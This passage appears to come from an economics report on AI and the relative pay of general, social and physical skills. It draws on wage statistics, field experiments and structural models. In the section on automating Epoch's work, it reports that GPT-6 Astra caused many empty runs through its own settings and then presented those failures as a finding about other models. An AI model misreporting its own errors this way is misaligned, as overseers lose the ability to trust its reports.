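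When a trade takes on many beginners, their lower pay can pull down the average and hide a boom. The official classification counts apprentices as members of the trade they are learning. An extreme assumption is that all 67,000 additional electricians earned only what electricians' helpers earn, $44,080. The remaining electricians would then have averaged about $74,200, a real rise of 3.3 per cent instead of a fall of 0.4 per cent. The true figure is presumably between the two, and even the upper one is less than a percentage point above the average rise for all workers.

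Overtime is a larger gap in the record, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes it from published wages, along with shift premiums, most bonuses and the earnings of self-employed people. An electrician who works 60 hours a week at a data centre may take home far more than before without any change in the published wage.

Data centres are the most visible source of demand. If building them added 320,000 construction jobs, that would be about 5 per cent of the 6.4 million people in construction and extraction occupations. If a 1 per cent rise in pay draws in 2 per cent more workers, pay would have to be about 2.5 per cent higher to fill those jobs. The effect on particular trades could be greater. If a third of the extra jobs were for electricians, by the same calculation their pay would have to be 7 per cent higher. The official wage data would not include any part of that increase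 that came after May 2025.

AI causes this demand only indirectly. Firms want data centres, which need wiring and cooling. A boom in hospitals or battery plants would raise electricians' pay just as much, and the effect will fade if construction slows. America's housing boom similarly hid the loss of factory jobs, but only until 2007.

The same spending also affects desk workers. Broady and colleagues note that Oracle began layoffs in early 2026 that could reach 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 staff, while it invested more in AI data centres. They also cite a report by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which suggests that technology companies are moving money from staff to AI even where AI has not taken over the jobs. If an office worker is laid off to pay for a data centre and an electrician is hired to wire it, this would look like a shift in value from general to physical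 skill, even if software had taken over none of the office worker's tasks.

Retirements and immigration policy change the supply of workers, so they should produce a different pattern from a rise in demand. The table shows the pattern to expect from each cause on its own, according to economic theory.

| Cause | Jobs in the trades | Pay in the trades | Where it should be strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
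| Data-centre building | Up | Up | Electricians and pipefitters near the sites |
| More retirements | Down | Up, mainly for experienced workers | Trades with long training |
| Fewer immigrant workers | Down | Up | Labouring, roofing, drywall |
| Displaced office workers entering physical jobs | Up | Down | Jobs that need little training |

Up to 2025, the number of electricians grew substantially while their pay stayed flat, which is consistent with rising demand that new recruits largely met. This does not look like a shortage caused by retirement, although retirements could hold down average pay for a time as apprentices replace the best-paid electricians. Elevator installers fit that explanation better, because their number fell slightly while their pay rose sharply.

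Construction labourers gained both jobs and real pay, which does not suggest that large numbers of displaced clerks were moving into building work. Drywall installers lost jobs while their pay stood still, which is more likely to reflect weak housebuilding than a shortage of immigrant workers. But the 2025 wage estimates combine six rounds of data collection, and only the last, in May 2025, came after the change of administration that January, so they contain almost no information about the effects of the tighter immigration policy since then.

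None of these causes changes what a robot or a language model can do, but which of them is at work matters a good deal for the relative value of physical skill. A young person who trains for four years to meet the demand for data centres depends on firms still building them in 2030, which is a less certain prospect than replacing a retiring generation of plumbers.

### How much three years can show

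Three years is long enough to detect a sudden shock. If language models had put a tenth of office workers out of a job by 2025, the unemployment comparison would easily have shown it. But three years is too short to measure a slow change in what employers pay for a skill, partly because of the data and partly because of how firms behave.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 1.1 million workplaces over three years and adjusts the older answers to the latest date. The May 2025 estimates therefore include wages that firms reported as early as November 2022, and would only faintly reflect a sharp change in the final year. The 2022 figures draw on answers going back to November 2019, and the Bureau warns that the pandemic reduced the response rate. Some of the apparent changes between the two rounds may therefore reflect the pandemic's fading effects.

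Firms also change wages slowly. Robots in the United States took more than a decade to have their full effect on local pay, and employment fell sooner. The fall in hiring of young people could be the start of a similar sequence for software AI, with pay falling later, or it could be a temporary slump in a few industries. Language models could also do much less on their own in May 2025 than in late 2026, so wages from that month are a poor guide to how today's models will affect pay.

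Past warnings about the labour market give some reason for patience. Anthropic cites a well-known estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily. Economists also still disagree about how many jobs were lost to Chinese imports, despite more than 20 years of data.

Researchers could settle some of this sooner by following individual workers through payroll and tax records, as the Dutch study of robots did. They could then see whether the pay of analysts and clerks in firms that adopt language models falls behind that of technicians and drivers in the same firms.

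## Controlled experiments: does AI replace or reward general and social skills?

Pay surveys show what happened to clerks as a group, but not whether a language model made any particular clerk better at the job. Experiments can measure that effect by randomly choosing who gets the tool, and they can compare AI with people by giving both the same task. If AI working alone does a task as well as a skilled person, employers need less of that skill. If AI helps weak workers more than strong ones, the skill still matters, but having more of it earns less extra pay. The forecast that general and social skills will gain value relative to physical skills assumes that neither happens on a large scale.

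### Assistants that helped the weakest most

In the first large trials, AI narrowed the performance gap between workers. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals with degrees short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 per cent less time, graders rated their work 18 per cent higher, and the weaker writers gained most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents while a software firm introduced a tool that suggested replies. Agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour with the tool, and the gain was roughly twice as large for the least experienced and close to nothing for the best.

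Programming showed the same pattern at first. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which 4,867 developers with an AI assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. But in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects, early-2025 tools made them 19 per cent slower, though they had expected to be 20 to 24 per cent faster. The sample was small and the tools are long out of date, so the slowdown probably no longer holds. The developers' wrong forecasts are a better reason for caution, since many claims about AI and productivity rest on workers' own impressions.

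Novices caught up with the experts, whether the experts slowed down or just did not improve. Danieli described the same process in routine jobs before language models.

### What people bring to an agent

An agent carries out many steps by itself, unlike an assistant that suggests the next sentence. The largest body of evidence on how skill matters when people use agents is observational. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to do it.

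Claude rated each user's expertise at the task in hand rather than their programming skill. An accountant who has never written code but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script has to enforce counts as an expert. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users at the intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

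Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, software professionals reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other occupations. Programming skill seems to have lost much of its advantage, while subject knowledge kept a good deal. Most of the benefit came from basic competence, and deep mastery added little.

These data don't show that the early trials' pattern has reversed and agents now help experts more than novices, because nobody in the data worked without AI. If an agent raised a novice's chance of success from 1 to 15 per cent and an expert's from 20 to 33, both would have gained about the same number of percentage points, and the novice's chance would have risen fifteenfold. Claude also judged the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and a smooth session makes its user look competent.

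Two small studies help explain why subject knowledge still matters. In one, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while they analysed data with an agent. Novices pasted in the request and accepted the output, whereas experts broke the job into parts and questioned the results. Both groups could produce work that looked finished, but expertise made more difference to whether the result was valid and whether the worker could defend it.

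*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days of trials with developers at a company. Work done with agents was unexpectedly worse than work done without them, and worst on the tasks where the researchers had expected agents to do best. Readability and code quality improved by the second day, but the programs still worked less well than those written without agents. The developers' inexperience with agents explains part of this, so practice might close more of the gap.

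### Machines working alone on expert problems

The most striking comparisons between AI and trained people come from medicine. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study published in *Science* in April, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital tested an OpenAI reasoning model. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and decisions about care. Some of the cases came from real patients in the hospital's emergency department.

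Microsoft's study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, made the task more like a consultation. The company's system, MAI-DxO, had to ask for information, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results came in, rather than receiving the whole case at once. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references and 22 per cent for physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians scored 47 per cent.

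The comparison somewhat favors the AI because the doctors worked alone, whereas a hospital would refer cases as hard as those in the journal to specialists. The simulation also did not test treatment or patient outcomes, and a study with real patients is still to come. The emergency cases are more informative because they resemble ordinary work and still show a 33-point gap.

Diagnosis is the expert part of a doctor's job, so Autor and Thompson's model predicts easier entry and lower pay if AI takes it over. A nurse with a diagnostic system, for example, might do some of what only a doctor does now. Nurses examine, inject and reassure, so this would shift pay from reasoning towards physical and social skills. Licensing rules limit this shift and could preserve doctors' pay long after machines become better than them at diagnosis.

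In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that six AI models had attempted 11 tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work, and that none could take over the jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how each piece of work was graded against the criteria a human employee would have to meet. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of them.

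The AI models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. When Fable 5.1 designed a chart from examples of the house style, it included so much that the chart was unreadable.

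Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

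A score of 82 per cent does not mean that AI has automated 82 per cent of the job, because a report with one serious error still needs someone to find it, usually a person who could have written the report. While AI still makes such errors, it makes the reviewer's general skill more productive and the junior's less necessary. Once it stops making them, the firm no longer needs the reviewer either. Epoch has already dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and now partly automates that step. Epoch's staff also set the standard for replacing themselves, so it may be higher than other employers would set.

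### Job interviews, persuasion and comfort

Most commentators expect dealing with people to be the last work left to humans. The best test of this so far was in recruitment. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or a voice AI. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and decided whom to hire. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the direct comparison covered only 53,660 applications, because some applicants could choose their interviewer.

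Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer. According to the abstract of the 2025 version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), 18 per cent more started the job and 17 per cent more were still in it after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. The people hired were no less productive, so the increase in offers was not simply a result of recruiters accepting worse candidates.

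Jabarian and Henkel concluded from the transcripts that the AI's advantage was consistency. Many recruiters conduct the same interview differently, and some forget to ask what matters. The AI covered the important topics every time while still responding to what the applicant said. This is a fairly routine social skill, so we can learn little from it about harder ones, such as negotiating with a hostile union.

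The AI interviews also had drawbacks. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical faults disrupted about 7 per cent of them, applicants found the voice less natural, and recruiters needed about twice as long to review the results. Yet nearly four in five applicants who were given a choice picked the AI. If a recruiter used to spend 20 minutes on an interview and 10 on reviewing it, using the AI would cut the total time by a third, to 20 minutes, all spent reviewing. The recruiter's job would then be to judge evidence rather than talk to applicants, a shift from social towards general skill.

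AI interviews may help recruiters most when applications reveal little about candidates. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) reports two field experiments in which recruiters shortlisted candidates using either CVs alone or CVs and the results of an AI interview. Candidates shortlisted with the AI interview results passed the final human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often. The margins of error are wide, and the larger estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The AI interview improved predictions much more for junior candidates than for others.

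Human interviewers also have to compete with AI on price. A professional interviewer in market research charges about $150 for half an hour, according to *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), while an AI interview of that length costs $20. Even if the human interview is better, few clients will pay seven times as much for every interview. They will probably use people only for the few interviews that matter most.

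Evidence on persuasion points the same way. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), 900 people debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal facts about its opponent, such as age and education, it was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the debates where one side did better than the other. Human debaters given the same facts made no use of them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a short debate with a stranger is very different from selling a house to a nervous couple.

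The value of comfort seems to depend on who gives it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than messages written by other people, but the effect weakened when recipients learned that AI had written them. A therapist's value may therefore depend on more than the words they use.

### One person with AI against a team

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) tested something close to Deming's idea of trading tasks. They had 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed balanced solutions.

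The AI supplied what the absent colleague knew, without a meeting. If that result carries over to ordinary office work, some of the coordination that employers pay for will disappear. In Gulati and colleagues' reading of job advertisements, workers with AI also kept more tasks to themselves. Colleagues were still useful, since the pairs with AI were the most likely to produce the very best ideas.

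Someone still has to direct AI agents, however, and people who lead other people well seem to be good at it. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested 249 leaders on puzzles such as finding the fault in a machine. Each leader had three followers, and the clues were divided among the whole team, so the leader had to ask the right questions, allocate time and reach a decision. Every leader did six puzzles with human followers and six with AI followers.

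Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53 per cent of the problems, while those one standard deviation below solved 10 per cent. Leaders' scores with human teams and with AI teams had a correlation of 0.81 after allowing for measurement error. The correlation was still 0.69 after Weidmann and colleagues removed the part that reflects intelligence and skill at puzzles. The best leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and let the conversation go back and forth, but they did not talk more than the others.

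Emotional skills mattered less for leading AI teams than human ones. Leaders who expressed positive emotion did better with human teams but no better with AI ones, and the ability to read emotions predicted success slightly more strongly with people. So leading AI teams perhaps rewards asking and organising more than warmth. This resembles the distinction Benzell and colleagues drew between leadership, which raised pay, and cooperation, which did not.

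The AI followers in this experiment played team members who each held some clues, not agents that write software or book travel. Nobody has yet linked the scores to people's careers. One hint from real work is that managers had the highest rate of verified success with Claude Code of any large occupation in Anthropic's records, slightly ahead of programmers. But managers may also be more inclined to tell the agent it has done what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

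### Whether customers pay more for a person

Workers can keep their jobs even when a machine outperforms them, if customers want a person to do the work. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human. According to Columbia Business School, research by Horton found that people valued art less when it was labelled as made by AI, and valued it less even than art labelled as joint work by a person and a machine.

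In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 654 people read part of a short story labeled as written by either a human or AI. Readers who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as much time on it as the others and offered as much money and effort to read the ending.

In the most thorough test, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026, *Creative destruction*) built a small market for computer games. Participants improved a plain game, such as one with falling blocks, by instructing a coding agent that did all the programming. Other participants then stated what they would pay to play the improved game for at least a minute instead of the plain one, with real money depending on their answers. Because the agent wrote everyone's code, the designers competed on ideas and taste, which many people regard as the skills that will survive automation.

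Another language model competed against the human amateurs, writing one message to the coding agent with no chance to test or improve the game. Players would still pay an average of 47 cents for its games, compared with 37 cents for the amateurs' games. Games by 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, did better than the amateurs' but also sold for less than the AI's. Players rated the AI's games more fun, polished and creative. There was also no small group of brilliant human designers at the top.

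The designers did not expect this result. Amateurs thought they would beat the AI by 9 cents and professionals by 17, but they changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

Conlon and Schwardmann then tested whether players preferred human work by telling some of them who had designed each game. The AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than the human-made games among uninformed players and 6.0 cents more among informed ones. The 0.8-cent difference is well within chance, and a preference for human work would have had to be worth around 7 cents to cancel the AI's lead. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer did not help the human-made games. The uninformed players had not guessed who designed the games, since they put the chance of a human designer at 59 per cent for the AI's games and 58 per cent for the human-made ones.

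Other evidence suggests that human involvement earns money in some markets. Mobilocard's company blog post *48% of ad buyers think viewers reject AI creative* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at New York University and Emory University in which advertisements made entirely by AI drew up to 19 per cent more clicks than experts' advertisements. Clicks on the AI advertisements fell by 31.5 per cent when viewers learned how they were made. Because clicks measure behaviour rather than opinion, this result contradicts the evidence from the game market. Perhaps people dislike the idea of a machine selling them something but don't mind one entertaining them.

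Another possible explanation is scarcity. The economist Alex Imas and a colleague found that people would pay about twice as much for the same good when they learned that some buyers would be shut out, according to JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*. In a later experiment, AI involvement cut that premium sharply, because buyers assumed that a machine could make endless copies. Imas expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where the human element is part of the product. A computer game is very far from that sector, because anyone can copy it and the buyer never meets the maker.

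None of these experiments involved selling a face-to-face service such as nursing, teaching or cutting hair. Most people whose jobs depend on social skills provide such services. The evidence so far is that customers will not pay extra for human ideas in a product they can download. The experiments did not test what customers would pay for a human to care for them in person.

### AI guidance for people who work with their hands

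All of these trials studied work done on a screen or over the phone, so they are limited evidence about physical skill. But AI can also advise a technician on site, by identifying a fault from a photograph or giving the next step of a repair. The customer support trial is the closest parallel, because its tool passed on the best agents' habits to the newest agents. If AI did the same in repair work, beginners would gain most, and the skills that come with experience would become less scarce.

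The hands would still have to do the work, though. The invented example below splits a repair into finding the fault and fixing it.

| Minutes per repair | Finding the fault | Fixing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran, no guidance | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Beginner, no guidance | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Veteran, with AI guidance | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Beginner, with AI guidance | 30 | 60 | 90 |

Without guidance, the beginner takes 80 minutes longer than the veteran, and slower hands account for 20 of those minutes. With guidance, the beginner takes 35 minutes longer, and slower hands still account for 20. The smaller gap should reduce the extra pay veterans receive, but physical skill now accounts for more than half of the gap, up from a quarter. Guidance of this kind would lower pay for the reasoning in a trade and leave pay for dexterity unchanged or raise it.

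A trial could check this by giving guidance to a random half of the veterans and a random half of the beginners, and timing the two parts of the job separately, since total time alone would hide the difference. Recording mistakes would also help, because a beginner who trusts a wrong diagnosis can do expensive damage, much as the novices who accepted whatever their data agent returned could end up with a complete but invalid analysis.

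How much AI guidance would lower tradespeople's pay depends on who is allowed to do the work. Where a licence is compulsory, a beginner with AI guidance still needs one to set up in business. An unlicensed handyman using the same guidance on a phone might take some of the small jobs.

### From more output to a wage

A trial result does not directly show how pay will change. The effect on pay depends first on how much of the job the task takes up. If AI cuts writing time by 40 per cent and writing fills a quarter of the week, the worker saves 10 per cent of the week. It also depends on demand for the extra output, as with the warehouse parcels. A trial that gives a tool to a few hundred people cannot measure that demand, because their extra work is too little to move the market price.

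Suppose customers pay $100 for a market report. A skilled analyst writes ten a week and a novice six. Every analyst in the market gets AI, which raises these numbers to eleven and nine. Novices gain more, as in the early trials. If half the analysts are skilled and nobody enters or leaves the market, output rises by 25 per cent, and the price has to fall until customers buy all the reports.

| | Price of a report | Skilled analyst's weekly pay | Novice's weekly pay |
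|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $1,000 | $600 |
| With AI, elasticity of demand 0.5 | $64 | $704 | $576 |
| With AI, elasticity of demand 1 | $80 | $880 | $720 |
| With AI, elasticity of demand 3 | $93 | $1,021 | $835 |

Demand again determines whether pay rises or falls, but it does not affect the gap between the two analysts. The skilled analyst earned 67 per cent more than the novice before AI and 22 per cent more afterwards in every row. A trial that compares weak and strong workers can therefore show something about the return to skill within a job, even though it cannot predict the job's average pay.

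When the elasticity is 1, the average stays at $800, so a survey of average wages would show no change even though the extra pay for general skill had fallen by two-thirds. Relative to a plumber whose pay had not changed, the skilled analyst would earn less than before and the novice would earn more.

Most analysts are also paid a salary rather than a fee per report, so the change would reach them slowly, through smaller rises and fewer vacancies. Their employers might keep part of the gain or pass it on to customers. A trial inside one firm also leaves out the firm's rivals, as the early studies of factories that bought robots did. Jabarian and Henkel randomised applicants, not recruiters, so their experiment can show that an AI conducts a good interview, but not how it affects the pay of the people who used to conduct them.

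## Projections from economic models and forecasters

Economists use structural models to project pay once every firm has a tool and people start to change jobs. These models are sets of equations for how firms hire and how people choose occupations. Researchers estimate a model's unknown quantities from past wages and careers, change the technology in the model, and solve it again for the new wages.

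An exposure score gives the model only one of its inputs, the list of tasks a machine could take over. The model also requires estimates of how much of each job those tasks make up, how good each worker would be at the remaining tasks, and how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Data on workers' skills are the hardest to find, because no survey tests people on dozens of tasks.

### Inferring skills from careers

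Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 O*NET task statements into 38 groups, such as physical labour, customer service and clinical procedures. They then had a language model write a time diary for each occupation to estimate the share of the working week spent on each group. In the 2025 version of their paper, they report that a single group takes up more than half of working time in only 2 per cent of occupations.

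The researchers inferred workers' skills from pay and job histories in the survey that began in 1979. Suppose a software engineer only writes code, while an economist spends half the time coding and half writing. If someone's log pay is 0.4 above the base rate as an engineer and 0.1 above it as an economist, the bundling equation implies a writing skill of −0.2, because 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.1. The evidence is weaker for someone who has only been an economist, since it suggests only that they would probably have earned less as an engineer. With enough careers, this method shows how widely each skill varies and which skills tend to go together.

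The method assumes that a person's skill at each task never changes. This assumption is least plausible in the trades, where people learn most of the craft on the job.

In their projection, Freund and Mann assume that language models take over a share of each task group equal to the share of its detailed tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully automatable. Most of the automation then falls on information processing. The result is conditional on this assumption and has no date.

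In this scenario, the returns to social skill and non-routine manual skill rise, and the return to analytical skill falls. In slides from June 2026, Freund and Mann sum up the manual result as "skilled trades are AI-proof". They attribute the shifts to changes in how people spend their time once software takes over part of the job.

Low-wage workers gain slightly more than high-wage workers, because analytical skill is concentrated among high earners and manual skill is not. The average effect is within about 3 per cent of zero at every wage level, but individual results vary much more. The largest gains and losses both go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations, depending on whether AI takes over what they were best at. Many of those who lose stay because the jobs they would otherwise choose have lost value too.

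Freund and Mann also checked the model against the past. They solved it with the mix of tasks in jobs before 2000 and again with the later mix, and the return to social skill rose much as Deming and the Swedish study had found. This is a good test of how the model turns changes in tasks into changes in returns, but it doesn't test the guess about which tasks AI will take over, because the historical task changes were already known. The check on returns also covers only social skill. The natural comparison for manual skill would be Roys and Taber's finding that its value rose among men without degrees.

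### When AI makes a task easier

In Freund and Mann's model, a machine either takes over a task or does not affect it. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models three ways AI can change a task. Augmentation makes everyone faster at it, automation hands it to a machine, and simplification lowers the skill it requires.

Althoff and Reichardt rate workers' skills and tasks' requirements on O*NET's scale from 1 to 7. A worker who falls short of a requirement produces less:

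output compared with a qualified worker = exp(−0.044 × shortfall²)

The full formula also gives highly skilled people an advantage at every task. A worker one level below a task's skill requirement produces about 4 per cent less, and a worker two levels below produces 16 per cent less. Suppose a report requires a verbal skill of 5 and AI lowers the requirement to 4. A writer at level 5 gains nothing, but a writer at level 3 is now one level short instead of two and produces about 14 per cent more.

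Althoff and Reichardt had language models rate how far AI could change about 19,500 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves 25 per cent of working time, does 22 per cent of tasks by itself, and most often lowers a skill requirement by one step. They estimated workers' skills from test scores in the 1979 survey and allowed skills to grow with practice.

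Average wages rise by 28 per cent in the moderate scenario, mostly because of augmentation. Inequality also falls, with the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th dropping by 24 per cent, compared with 13 per cent under slow progress and 33 per cent under rapid progress. It falls because simplification helps weaker workers catch up with their colleagues and lets more people enter demanding occupations, which lowers relative pay in those occupations. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

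In this model, AI lowers the value of every skill, verbal skill the most and manual and mathematical skill the least. AI simplifies writing, judgement and critical thinking the most, and equipment maintenance, repair and installation the least. Degrees in mechanics, engineering and cosmetology therefore gain value relative to those in law, political science and philosophy.

Both models imply that software AI raises the value of physical skill relative to much of general skill, but they disagree about social skill. Freund and Mann project a higher return to it, and Althoff and Reichardt a lower one. Which is right depends on whether AI helps poor communicators more than good ones. If AI only removes paperwork, a good negotiator spends more time negotiating and earns more. If it also coaches poor negotiators, the gap between them and good ones shrinks. Beginners gained most in the customer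 support trial, which supports Althoff and Reichardt's projection for conversations that software can follow and prompt, though face-to-face care may be different.

Job advertisements provide some evidence that AI is simplifying the occupations that Althoff and Reichardt expected it to. Before 2022, the expertise required in these occupations showed no unusual trend. By early 2026, each additional standard deviation of predicted simplification was associated with a fall of 0.4 standard deviations in the expertise required in advertisements. However, the measure counts specialised words, so part of the fall could reflect a change in how firms write advertisements.

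The 1979 survey measured manual skill with written tests of mechanical principles and of knowledge about cars and workshops, which don't measure the ability to carry heavy furniture. The projection for manual skill is therefore better evidence about mechanics than about furniture movers.

The estimated wage gain also depends heavily on the cost of learning to use AI. When Althoff and Reichardt included this cost, which they estimate at about a quarter of a worker's output, the average gain fell from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Inequality still fell by 15 per cent, so the results for relative wages are less sensitive to this cost than those for wage levels. The model also leaves out unemployment, so it cannot show a skill losing value through job losses.

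### Nearby jobs lose value together

Displaced workers' losses depend on which other occupations they can move into. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, places 306 occupations in a space with cognitive, manual and interpersonal dimensions. Workers move more easily between occupations that are closer together in this space. Earlier automation mostly affected manual occupations, while AI mostly affects cognitive ones.

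Because each technology affects a cluster of similar occupations, the jobs that workers can move to most easily are affected too. Fan therefore finds small shifts in employment and large differences in pay. For example, suppose firms want 20 per cent fewer bookkeeping hours at the old wage, and the wage elasticity of hiring is 1. If only bookkeeping is affected and bookkeepers leave readily, with an elasticity of 3, their pay falls by about 5 per cent. If demand for payroll and claims work also falls, reducing the elasticity of leaving to 1, their pay falls by about 10 per cent.

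While AI is mainly software, physical workers are protected from competition with the people it displaces, because a displaced analyst is more likely to look for another desk job than to take up roofing. This protection is weaker in jobs that need little training. If robots spread to driving, packing and cleaning at once, the same tendency to look for similar work would hurt physical workers, because those displaced would compete for the remaining physical jobs.

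### Skills learned at first hand

Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, suggests that some skills might never lose their value because AI learns from records, chiefly text, while some human skills come from living through situations that leave no adequate record. An example is sensing that a patient who says "I'm fine" is not. Wong calls these skills first-personal and assumes that AI has none of them, however much computing power it uses.

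This matters most for tasks that need both kinds of skill at once. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, Wong's equation for such a task becomes:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ recorded skill + 0.5 ÷ first-hand skill)

A person who scores 1 on both recorded and first-hand skill has an output of 1. An AI with a recorded skill of 100 and no first-hand skill produces nothing, but an AI with a recorded skill of 3 and a first-hand skill of 0.6 would match the person, because 0.5 ÷ 3 + 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 1. The protection therefore depends on AI's first-hand skill staying at or very near zero.

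In Wong's main simulation, the real price of first-hand skill rises steadily to about 4.5 times its starting level as computing gets cheaper. The price of ordinary cognitive skill falls by 6 per cent, then rises to about 3.3 times its starting level because people still need that knowledge to do the protected tasks.

These multiples illustrate the mechanism and are of little use as forecasts. They assume that humans permanently keep half of all tasks. If humans keep only a quarter, the price of first-hand skill rises about fifteenfold, a figure that Wong warns against taking literally. If the protected tasks rely mostly on recorded knowledge, the ranking reverses and cognitive skill gains 36 per cent relative to first-hand skill.

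Wong's argument covers some physical skills, such as a surgeon's touch and a craftsman's feel for materials, but the assumption looks weak for these. Robots already learn from people who operate them remotely, which produces a record of the skill that text doesn't provide. Current machines have little sense of touch, but engineers can work on that. The assumption is more plausible for care and teaching, though the AI interviewers that outdid professional recruiters show that a machine can learn a good deal about conversation from recordings.

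The table compares the four models.

| Model | Skills | What AI does | Do robots improve? | Skills that gain in relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freund and Mann | 38 task skills, fixed for life | Takes over part of each task | No | Social and non-routine manual |
| Althoff and Reichardt, 2026 | Manual, maths, social, technical and verbal, which grow with practice | Speeds up, takes over or simplifies tasks | No | Manual and maths |
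| Fan | Cognitive, manual and interpersonal | Hits a cluster of cognitive jobs | Earlier automation only | Manual, by implication |
| Wong | Recorded and first-hand | Takes over tasks that can do without first-hand skill | No | First-hand, if the protected tasks rely on it |

### Software first, robots later

None of these projections accounts for improvements in robots. They describe a period in which software AI improves and spreads while robots that can work in a house or on a building site remain rare or expensive. Physical skill gains relative value in that period, mainly because general skill loses value. If robots later became cheaper and more capable, they would take over physical work and physical skill would lose value too, so its relative value would rise and then fall.

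The best estimate of how robots would affect pay comes from an earlier version of the paper on simplification, in which Althoff and Reichardt (2025) first modelled generative AI alone, then added robots and self-driving vehicles. In their model, average wages rose by 24 per cent in the first case and 39 per cent in the second. But total pay in food preparation, farming, production and transport went from a large gain to a large loss, because these jobs require manual skill and little else, and so had no protection once machines could do the physical part.

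Total pay in teaching and in community and social services more than doubled, but the return to social skill fell further. Demand for teachers can rise sharply while the extra pay for being an unusually good one shrinks, because AI helps the others keep up. The return to manual skill also fell further, and only the return to mathematical skill rose. For a young person, these results better support choosing a social job than trying to become exceptionally good with people.

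Althoff and Reichardt warned that the robot estimates were more uncertain than the rest, and the main text of the 2026 version leaves them out. The estimates depend on language models' judgements of what future robots could do. The analysis compares an economy with robots to one without them and does not model how long the change takes.

The length of the software stage matters a great deal to anyone learning a trade. An apprentice who starts in 2027 and qualifies in 2031 might work until about 2070. If robots that can do the craft become cheap in 2045, the apprentice gets 14 of about 40 working years before the skill loses value. If they become cheap in 2065, the apprentice gets about 34. A warehouse worker's strength is likely to lose value sooner, because robots already lift and carry commercially.

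The first stage can also last longer if young people expect automation and avoid a trade years before robots can do it, which keeps its existing workers scarce.

### How long the gap could last

The gap between the stages depends on when software AI changes office pay and when robots become cheaper than people for a large share of physical work. Growth forecasts give a rough idea of the first date. Althoff and Reichardt cite a survey by Karger and colleagues (2026), in which economists expected moderate AI progress to raise annual economic growth from 2.4 to 2.9 per cent. The table shows the extra growth that each group's forecasts imply.

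| Forecasters | Extra growth by 2050, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Economists | 23.4 |
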